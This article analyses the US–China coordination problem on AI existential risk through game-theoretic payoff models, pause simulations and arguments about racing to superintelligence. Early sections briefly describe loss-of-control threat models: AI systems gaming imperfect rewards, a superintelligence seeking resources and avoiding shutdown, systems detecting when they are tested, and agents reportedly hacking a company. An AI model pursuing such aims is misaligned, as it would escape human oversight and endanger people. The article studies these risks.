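# The coordination problem between the United States and China on AI existential risk

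## Two rivals, one shared risk

The coordination problem between the United States and China on AI existential risk is one of mutual restraint. Each government may want to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe but may still hesitate to slow its own developers, or to move computing power from building stronger systems to making them safer, unless it expects the other to do the same. Economists, philosophers and scholars of international relations have studied the problem largely through game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. They often conclude that neither country can solve it alone, but that conclusion holds only under some assumptions.

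An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its long-term prospects. People in China as well as the West worry that AI poses such a risk. Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), and most of its contributors come from Chinese companies, universities and public bodies. "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" is one of its five categories of harm, and the first example is loss of control over highly autonomous systems. The writers do not speak for the Chinese government. They consider crime, disinformation and damage to critical systems more pressing for now, and acknowledge that the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe remain poorly understood.

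### Loss of control and misuse

In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people either cannot regain it or could do so only at extreme cost. This definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also uses it, but cautions that loss of control need not mean extinction, because humanity might survive but be permanently marginalized.

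Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain how this might come about in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they like, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways of getting it. Even when the behaviour looks right, many different goals could produce it, and developers mostly cannot tell which one they have instilled. If the system were a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain, then gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve whatever goal it had. It could endanger people without being hostile, simply because they were in the way.

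How likely this is remains an open question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none. Some elements of the scenario have since appeared in practice. Frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This evidence does not settle what a far more capable system would do.

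An AI system that follows instructions can still be catastrophically misused. A person or group could use it to do enormous damage, for instance by making a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

### Shared costs, private gains

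*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens both the state that built it and that state's rival. A system that escaped its developers' control in California would be a problem for Shanghai too, and vice versa. A pathogen that a terrorist group designed with an AI model would threaten both countries in much the same way.

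*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The country that develops AGI first receives the first mover's payoff. The other also receives a positive payoff, because the technology spreads and latecomers use it too, but influence over standards, access to new markets and military advantage go mainly to the first. If either country sacrifices safety for speed, both lose the same amount, even if the other did not.

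A government deciding whether to hurry weighs the full benefit of a lead against only the harm to its own country, and leaves out the harm to its rival's population. Most of the reasoning about the two countries rests on this shared-risk argument. The argument covers accidents and misuse by third parties. It does not cover a state that keeps firm control of a powerful system and turns it against its rival, because the harm would then be one-sided and the state would count it as a benefit.

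A shared danger does not automatically make anyone careful. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them.

### Why the United States and China

The United States and China are at the forefront of AI development, and models of the coordination problem usually include only these two countries. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the world has more than two powers, but defend the simplification on the grounds that few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

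It is less clear that both countries are racing. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by investments of over 53 billion dollars. Rendall and colleagues are sceptical. In their reading, China's public statements and conduct do not look like those of a state determined to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. One company's roadmap is thin evidence of a national strategy, so "race" is best understood here as something that could happen, whether or not it already has.

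A government can stop companies within its borders from cutting corners by setting a safety rule for all of them and punishing those that break it. Rendall and colleagues note that this is much harder between sovereign states. No court can make the United States or China halt a training run, and both hold a veto in the UN Security Council. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that states have no common superior. Each side will therefore keep a promise of restraint only as long as it finds the promise worth keeping.

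Rivals have nevertheless made promises of this kind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of what a pause in frontier AI would require, lists the Soviet-American limits on strategic arms, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris Agreement on emissions. All three relied on terms the parties could check. Gan adds that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and both would be true of a pause between two leading AI powers.

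### The payoff table

Here, *restraint* means that a state pauses, caps or slows its frontier AI development, or shifts effort from capability to safety. In a *race*, both states develop frontier AI at full speed. A *breakout* occurs when one state advances, usually in secret, while the other maintains its restraint.

If each government can only restrain itself or advance, there are four possible outcomes. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

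| | China restrains itself | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | C, C | S, T |
| **US advances** | T, S | R, R |

A state's payoff is C when both states restrain themselves, R when both race, T (the temptation) when only it advances, and S (the sucker's payoff) when only the other advances.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but care more about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because whoever left would be drinking coffee alone. Identifying the equilibria isn't enough to predict which shop they will end up in, and an equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anybody.

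A *dominant* choice is one that serves a player better whatever the other player does. If both players have one, the game has a single equilibrium, which can be a bad one. Abraham and colleagues retell the standard case, the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at the RAND research institute in 1950. The police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether the other talks or stays silent. So both talk, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In the table's notation, a prisoner's dilemma has T > C > R > S.

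### A worked example

Gan assigns numbers to the four payoffs, and the rest of the argument uses them too. Survival is worth 1 to each country, regardless of who is in charge. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally, 2 each, unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. A catastrophe wipes out the value of survival and control for both countries. Whether or not one occurs, development spending lowers an advancing country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2.

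Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times what the country would then hold, minus its cost. Write Y for survival and Z for control, p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the chance of catastrophe when no, one or two countries advance, a for the cost of advancing and d for the cost of pausing:

- C = (1 − p₀)(Y + ½Z) − d = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − a = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = (1 − p₂)(Y + ½Z) − a = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
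- S = (1 − p₁)Y − d = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 2.5 by also holding back and 3.2 by advancing. If China advances, the United States gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy for the United States, and for China too, because its payoffs are the same. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. Of the 1.5 that each country loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money spent on racing.

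A breakout by either country raises the risk of catastrophe for both. The country that breaks out gains its rival's half of control, worth 2, with an 80 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.6. It spends 0.6 more on development and loses 0.3, a tenth of the 3 it already held, to the extra ten percentage points of catastrophe risk, leaving a net gain of 0.7. The rival loses the same 0.3 to the added risk, in which it had no say, as well as the 1.6 of control, and drops from 2.5 to 0.6. The two countries' combined payoff is 5.0 under mutual restraint, 3.8 after a breakout and 2.0 in a race.

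Gan chose these numbers rather than estimating them, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control and that the probabilities are also inputs. Catastrophe figures vary widely in the literature. Gan's example uses 40 percent when both countries advance, a separate simulation in the same paper gives 80 percent for a full-speed race, and Roussel and colleagues attach a 15 percent risk to racing.

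The boldest assumption is probably that control is worth four times as much as survival without it. Someone who regards human extinction as far worse than losing a geopolitical contest would reverse these weights. If survival is set at 10 and everything else stays the same, the formulas give C = 10.6, T = 10.4, R = 6.4 and S = 7.8. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The original example shows how two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can end up racing, but not that Washington and Beijing are in that position. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is among the works that order the payoffs differently. The next section discusses this dispute.

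### What the game leaves out

A two-player model simplifies a situation with many players. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Some of these programmes could become important once the leaders hold back.

The game also treats each government as a single decision-maker that controls its companies. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, though they acknowledge that firms and researchers also compete among themselves. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the American lobbying on the subject to the tech industry, which has its own interest in how the government sees China. The example also gives both countries equal stakes and costs, so the size of the American lead doesn't affect the payoffs, and it assumes that both sides know all the numbers.

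The largest simplification is that both sides decide only once, at the same time. A government in this game cannot signal its intentions, inspect the other side's data centres, or respond to a breakout it catches in time. Arms control consists largely of such measures, and later sections add them back, along with the differences between the two countries.

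## Is it a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country wants to advance even when it knows the other is holding back. The problem is much milder if one ranking changes, so that each state prefers mutual restraint to breaking out alone (C > T) but would still rather race than be the only one holding back (R > S). This is an *assurance game*, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race. The states may still race, but only because each fears that the other will.

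In Gan's worked example, T was 3.2 and C was 2.5, with a 20 percent chance that a lone racer would cause a catastrophe. If we raise that chance and leave every other number alone, T falls by 0.05 for each extra percentage point:

- T = (1 − p₁) × 5 − 0.8, which drops below 2.5 once p₁ passes 34 percent.

At 35 percent, R is still 1.0 and S has fallen to 0.45. T is 2.45, which is now less than C, still at 2.5, so the dilemma has become an assurance game. We calculated the 34 percent figure from Gan's formulas, and it is not an estimate of the real risk.

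Gan puts the risk at 40 percent when both countries race, so the example becomes an assurance game only if one racer is nearly as dangerous as two. Whether that's plausible depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from haste, a state without a close rival can take more care, and its risk might well be half that of a race. But perhaps nobody knows how to control a superintelligence at any speed. In that case one racer could be about as dangerous as two, and with a 40 percent risk for a lone racer, T would be only 2.2. Much of the disagreement in the literature depends on this point, though few of the papers put it this way.

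If the value of strategic control falls from 4 to below about 2.7, the same formulas put S above R, so a state facing a racing rival does better to hold back. T drops below C only when control is worth less than 2. Between 2 and about 2.7, each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, a game called chicken. Below 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. The dilemma can therefore give way to games other than an assurance game, depending on which number changes.

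### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues work through these possibilities in a model with two unequal states. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 and has not yet gone through peer review. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses, and five quantities decide what it prefers:

- Δ, the capability gap, combines computing power, research progress and economic size. Zero means parity.
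- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- K is the cost of losing control, on the same scale. Both states pay it. (Roussel and colleagues write it as C, a letter that already has a meaning here.)
- σ stands for technological uncertainty.
- s is the level of safety. It equals 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

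If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is a logistic curve that equals one half at parity and climbs towards 1 as the lead grows. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a speed boost, b = (1 − s)/σ, which raises its chance of winning from P to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−b)). At parity, with σ at 0.1, the boost is 1.5 and the lone racer's chance rises from 50 to 82 percent.

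A pause in this model slows the contest without ending it. If both states pause, one of them still gets to superintelligence eventually, and does so safely. Each state's expected payoff is therefore

- chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s)K] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s)K].

Comparing these payoffs gives each state two thresholds for K. Write L for the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice.

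- It prefers to match a rival's pause (C > T) once K exceeds W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × L − 1.
- It prefers to pause even against a racing rival (S > R) once K exceeds sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × L − 1.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues present their results as charts; the numbers here and below come from putting values into their formulas.

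| Cost of losing control (K) | C | T | R | S | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

When K is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, which is part of what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When K is 3, they are in Trust, which is the assurance game. When K is 10, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses without needing to know what the other is doing.

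Because a safe defeat is worth zero in this version, K is the ratio of the harm of losing control to the benefit of winning. A government would have to put that ratio below 1.6 to be in a dilemma. That is low for anyone who has human extinction in mind, and it is the main reason to doubt that the dilemma is inevitable. But the threshold depends on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. They also note that median forecasts of outright extinction are often closer to 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the thresholds at parity become about 2.9 and 5.2. The upper one falls because s sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a safer racer is also a slower one.

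Raising the uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Racing alone now raises a state's chance of winning to only 68 percent, so racing is less tempting, and the range in which the two sides need to trust each other becomes much narrower. In the formula, σ measures how far luck, as opposed to capability, decides who builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so somebody always builds it.

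A smaller prize also helps. If W is 0.7 and σ is back at 0.1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one state is ahead, the two have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose Δ is 0.1, which gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader will match a pause once K passes 0.4, but the follower won't until K reaches 2.8, because it has a greater need for the boost from racing. A mutual pause is therefore possible only once K reaches 2.8. Once K passes 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower would rather join it than race alone, so a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome at a much lower K than at parity. With a larger lead, there is also a range of K in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this fourth world Subversion, and the next section examines it.

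In this model, one racer is almost as dangerous as two because only the winner's safety level counts. At parity, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both race and about 12 percent if one does. This assumption is a large part of why restraint is attractive in the model. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would add to the risk.

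### The value of coming first

Abraham and colleagues use fewer ingredients. Write A for the first mover's payoff, B for the second mover's and h for the harm that both suffer if either accelerates. Countries that develop at the same pace have an even chance of coming first. One that keeps to a baseline pace while the other accelerates comes first with a lower probability, x. In the letters of the payoff table:

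- C = ½A + ½B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − h
- R = ½A + ½B − h
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − h

T is greater than C when (½ − x)(A − B) is greater than h. The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better first place is than second, and h is the harm. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the left side is larger, and if it is smaller they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoffs of an assurance game.

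Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 2. If the harm is 1, the payoffs are T = 7, C = 6, R = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 3, C is still 6 but T drops to 5, R to 3 and S to 1, so each side does better by holding back as long as the other does too.

Because the model assumes that two racing countries are exactly as dangerous as one, R stays above S however large the harm becomes. Once its rival has accelerated, a country faces the same harm whatever it does, and holding back only lowers its chance of coming first. The model therefore has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, and no government in it would restrain itself alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might increase the risk, and that this would change the game. In the example, if the second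 country added more than 2 to the harm, holding back would become the better reply to a racing rival.

If one racer is as dangerous as two, a country has good reason not to break an agreement, because racing alone would expose it to the full danger. But once its rival is racing, joining in adds no danger. Together, these effects produce an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes.

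Governments can also revise their policies along the way. In the repeated version of the model, a round passes without AGI with probability q. In that case the countries collect whatever their AI has earned so far and go on to another round. When AGI arrives, the game ends. Write v(C) for a country's interim return when both restrain themselves and v(T) for its return when it alone accelerates. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

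- ((1 − q)/q) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − h] < v(C) − v(T).

With the harm at 1, the bracket in the example equals 1, so a one-time decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. But if the decision is repeated and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as each country gains about 0.11 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be 1.

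Even the smaller margin may be hard to achieve, because a country whose developers hurry would normally expect to have better AI to sell in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues derive a weaker requirement by letting the countries punish cheating with a permanent race. If AGI is unlikely enough in each round, mutual restraint only has to bring higher returns per round than a mutual race, though each country must be able to detect the other's cheating. Under either requirement, the interim returns count for less as AGI gets closer. If the underlying game is a dilemma, restraint is therefore hardest to sustain just before AGI arrives, when it matters most.

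### Is the prize worth having?

Neither model explains how much winning is worth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence is valuable enough to race for, it is also too dangerous to race for. It bases this argument on two assumptions made by advocates of an American sprint, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One is that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments are rational and understand this.

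One consequence is a risk of war. If Beijing understood that an American project would leave China defenceless, it would have good reason to wreck the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the conflict limited. Washington could hardly avoid this by working in secret, since the project would be too big to hide. Beijing might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the United States could not count on winning.

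Loss of control is also more worrying on these assumptions. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities jumped very suddenly, which is also when control is likely to be hardest. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people directing it would have overwhelming power over their own country as well as its enemies. That would make a coup much easier, threatening the liberal democracy the project was meant to defend.

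Their illustrative payoffs, interpreted to match their text, are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. The argument requires only that each state prefer mutual restraint (C) to winning alone (T), even if only slightly.

Katzke and Futerman also show how such a state could still decide to build superintelligence. Suppose Washington is close to building it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. Washington also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Washington would go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10 percent. A later section discusses how much confidence a state needs in its rival.

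I find the point about domestic power the least convincing of the three as a prediction of what governments will do. Citizens and legislators have good reason to fear power being concentrated in a few hands, but a leader who expected to be one of the few in charge might see that as a benefit of winning.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that Katzke and Futerman grant. A state with very advanced AI might well dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but not necessarily a rival one step behind. If AI progresses through many levels, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15 to dominate it.

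They give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to get. Additional computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pulling ahead. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. It can also steal the leader's model, since they rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. If all that failed, a desperate rival could turn to sabotage or missiles. Military strength also still depends heavily on the number of weapons a country can produce, which software alone does not increase.

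The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this might happen, but answer that a state has an advantage only as long as it controls its systems, and that control would be least secure during such an explosion. They don't regard any of this as conclusive. Better security, or more efficient training methods that a leader kept secret, could restore a large lead.

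They build up their case in four payoff tables, starting with the game as supporters of racing see it.

| Stage of the argument | C | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Which game it is depends only on the order of the payoffs. The dangers of a race, which take up much of the paper, lower R from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If anything, it is more tragic, because the race that both sides are drawn into is now worse. To change the game, an argument has to lower T or raise C. Doubts about the value of winning lower T to the level of C, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

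The last row is open to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise C to 5 because cooperating states could share safety research, build trust and reduce the chance of war. Those benefits depend on cooperation working, and whether it can work is part of the dispute. Still, a modest increase in C would break the tie.

This argument and Katzke and Futerman's are both reasons to think T is low, but they can't both apply at full strength, so simply adding them together would understate T. If superintelligence brings only a modest advantage, Beijing has less reason to bomb a data centre over it, and its owners are less able to seize power at home. The danger of losing control is at least partly an exception, since a system might escape its developers without being able to win a war for them.

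Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because each side's behaviour affects the other's. A government that races because it expects its rival to race may give that rival a reason to do so.

### Racing despite the danger

If racing is so dangerous, why would anyone do it? Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, gives an answer that does not rely on governments being ignorant or reckless. Tan, a finance researcher, begins with a standard result about investment: when the outcome is very uncertain and the decision irreversible, it usually pays to wait. Yet in Tan's view the United States and China are accelerating while acknowledging that AI could end in catastrophe. (Rendall and colleagues, as we saw, doubt that China is racing at all.)

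In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. It is worth V, costs I to build and works safely with probability π, which rises the longer the states spend on safety research. If it fails, both suffer a loss D. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower, which keeps a share f of the value. Their payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: fπV − (1 − π)D

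The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2f)π). Because this threshold doesn't depend on D, a disaster ten times worse would not make either state hesitate longer.

The leader comes out ahead on average only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − f)π), which does rise with D. When V lies between the earlier value and this one, a state would rather lead than follow even though it expects to lose by leading. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

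Suppose, for illustration, that π is 0.8, I is 1, D is 20, and the winner takes everything, so f is zero. The suicide region then runs from V = 1.25 to V = 6.25. If V is 4, the leader's expected payoff is −1.8 and the follower's is −4. Each state would therefore rather cause the risk itself than wait for the other to cause it.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from launching a nuclear attack can expect to survive if its enemy refrains too, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike first. In the AGI model, waiting does not protect a state, because its rival's mistake would ruin it anyway.

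However, Tan compares leading only with following, and never compares either with both states waiting. In the numerical example, if neither deployed, each would get zero, which is better than −1.8. At that moment the states have the preferences of an assurance game: waiting together is best, leading comes next and following is worst. But waiting together is unstable if V keeps growing, because each state can foresee a time when the other will want to deploy, and so has a reason to move slightly earlier. The model persuasively explains how two frightened governments could talk themselves into a race, but it doesn't prove that they would race if each were confident that the other would wait.

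The cancellation also applies only to harms that fall equally on the leader and the follower. A missile strike on the leader's data centres, or a coup in its capital, would hurt the leader far more. Those are two of the three dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, and they would still be reasons not to go first. Tan proposes making the leader pay an extra penalty for a catastrophe, which would also discourage going first, although no court could impose it on a superpower. Tan also suggests sharing the gains, and the reason to lead disappears as the follower's share approaches half.

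In the cases so far, fear of catastrophe either encouraged restraint or made no difference, but Tan also describes a case in which it speeds up the race. Suppose each state believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's. Each then has an extra reason to lead, which is to stop the side it considers less careful from deploying first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a state puts its own probability at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium in the example is 2. That is more than the entire cost of building the system, so the state would prefer leading to following even if AGI brought no economic value. The premium grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so a limited disaster that convinced both governments of the danger could make each more eager to build AGI first.

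### Payoffs as governments see them

All of these models depend on what the two governments believe. Abraham and colleagues assume that Washington and Beijing assess the risks and rewards in the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat K as an objective number, the same for both. Both groups acknowledge this serious limitation.

In Roussel and colleagues' example at parity, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. If one government puts K at 5 and the other puts it at 1, the less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one would match a pause, but it won't pause alone until K reaches 8.9, so it races too. A mutual race is the only stable outcome, even though one government has assurance-game preferences. This holds whether the more worried government is Washington or Beijing. Even if both put K at 5, each would still need to know that the other did in order to pause.

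Roussel and colleagues believe perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the statement two months later in which leading researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI the following month, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of safety institutes.

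This is reasonable evidence that the subject has become respectable, but much weaker evidence about K. The polls measure public opinion, mostly in the United States, and Roussel and colleagues cite no Chinese poll. The government measures they list date from 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, and *Against racing to AGI* quotes its statement that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. An administration that worries about losing control could still publish such a plan, but the plan is hard to read as a sign that this worry now outweighs the appeal of winning.

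Alarm about AI also doesn't imply restraint, because K measures how bad losing control would be *relative to* the benefit of winning. News of more capable systems is likely to raise a government's estimate of both, and if both double, K stays the same. Polls that ask people whether AI worries them don't measure which is growing faster.

Alarm about AI may also make officials more inclined to race if they distrust the other country. An American official who reads about a dangerous new system might conclude that nobody should build the next one, or that China, above all, must not be the one to build it. A Chinese official could draw the second conclusion about the United States.

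## What happens if one country slows down alone

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, S, the payoff for holding back alone, is a fixed number. In practice it depends on timing, because a country that stops for six months with a year's lead gives up much less than one that stops when the two are level. So the claim that neither country can slow down alone depends partly on how quickly the other would catch up.

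### How fast a follower catches up

Gan studies this with a model of a leader and a follower. Capability ranges from 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and runs at full speed whatever the leader does.

The follower advances through its own research, at speed r, and through *diffusion*, which means learning what the leader has already worked out by reading it, copying it or stealing it. Each month diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G between the two. In the simplest version, where r stays constant:

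- follower's speed = r + δG

A wide gap leaves a lot to copy and a narrow one leaves little. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks from its initial size G₀ at exactly this speed, so after t months it is

- G(t) = (G₀ + r/δ)e^(−δt) − r/δ

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to draw level:

- catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/r

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A lead is usually stated as the time the follower would need to close the gap at its current speed, or G₀/(r + δG₀). Catching up takes longer than that because diffusion fades as the gap shrinks, so the follower has to cover the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

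Gan bases the two times on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months. With a six-month lead, the formulas give a u of about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. The follower then closes the first half of the gap in under four months and takes more than eight to close the second. In the full simulation, where research speeds up as computing power grows and AI improves, diffusion initially supplies 81 percent.

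Nobody has measured that share of the follower's progress. It is inferred by assuming that both borrowed times are right. In the simple version, a lead of four months would imply a share of 94 percent, and a lead of eight months would imply 58 percent.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it moves at a steady pace, the gap approaches (leader's pace − r)/δ. The follower therefore never overtakes a leader whose pace is at least r, the pace of the follower's own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower will eventually pass it, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first.

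In the simulation, the leader normally spends half its computing power on capability research, but it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent and stay ahead. It can cut this far because the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, and because research speed in the model rises only with the square root of computing power. If the leader cuts the share to 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

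Even if the leader stays ahead, any pace slower than the follower's starting speed narrows the gap and leaves the leader less time to react if something goes wrong. Close to the threshold, it would have almost no time to react.

### What a lone pause buys

In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leading country alone pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability research into safety. If both countries pause for those 12 months, it falls to 27 percent, so the leader's pause alone achieves nearly all of the reduction.

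This surprising result comes from how the model treats safety research. What a country learns about safety makes every later, more capable system less dangerous. A year of safety research at the normal level cuts the later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and the formulas imply that a paused leader learns roughly twice as fast as normal. The follower spends the year advancing to a capability level the leader has already reached, where the danger is still fairly low. Three quarters of the danger on a full-speed path comes in the second half of the capability scale. The follower's systems account for 10 of the 29 percentage points.

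In this model, a lone pause helps a great deal, but the leading country can safely sustain it for only 12 months before its rival catches up. If the rival also pauses, both can continue for longer. The chance of catastrophe is 7 percent after 24 months of mutual restraint and 2.3 percent after 36 months.

The danger of a longer pause depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead. Gan also works out what happens if the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower advances. The follower passes it, but the leader still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research is slow, while the leader accumulates chips throughout the pause. The leader could therefore safely pause for much longer than a year if being second for a while did no lasting harm, but it would never regain the lead if the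 follower could use its systems during that time to cripple the leader's programme.

The results also depend heavily on what happens when the first country finishes. The figures so far are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries' systems then ends, for instance because the first country uses its AI to defend against the other's. This is a demanding assumption, because the first country would have to neutralise a rival superpower's AI projects without starting a war.

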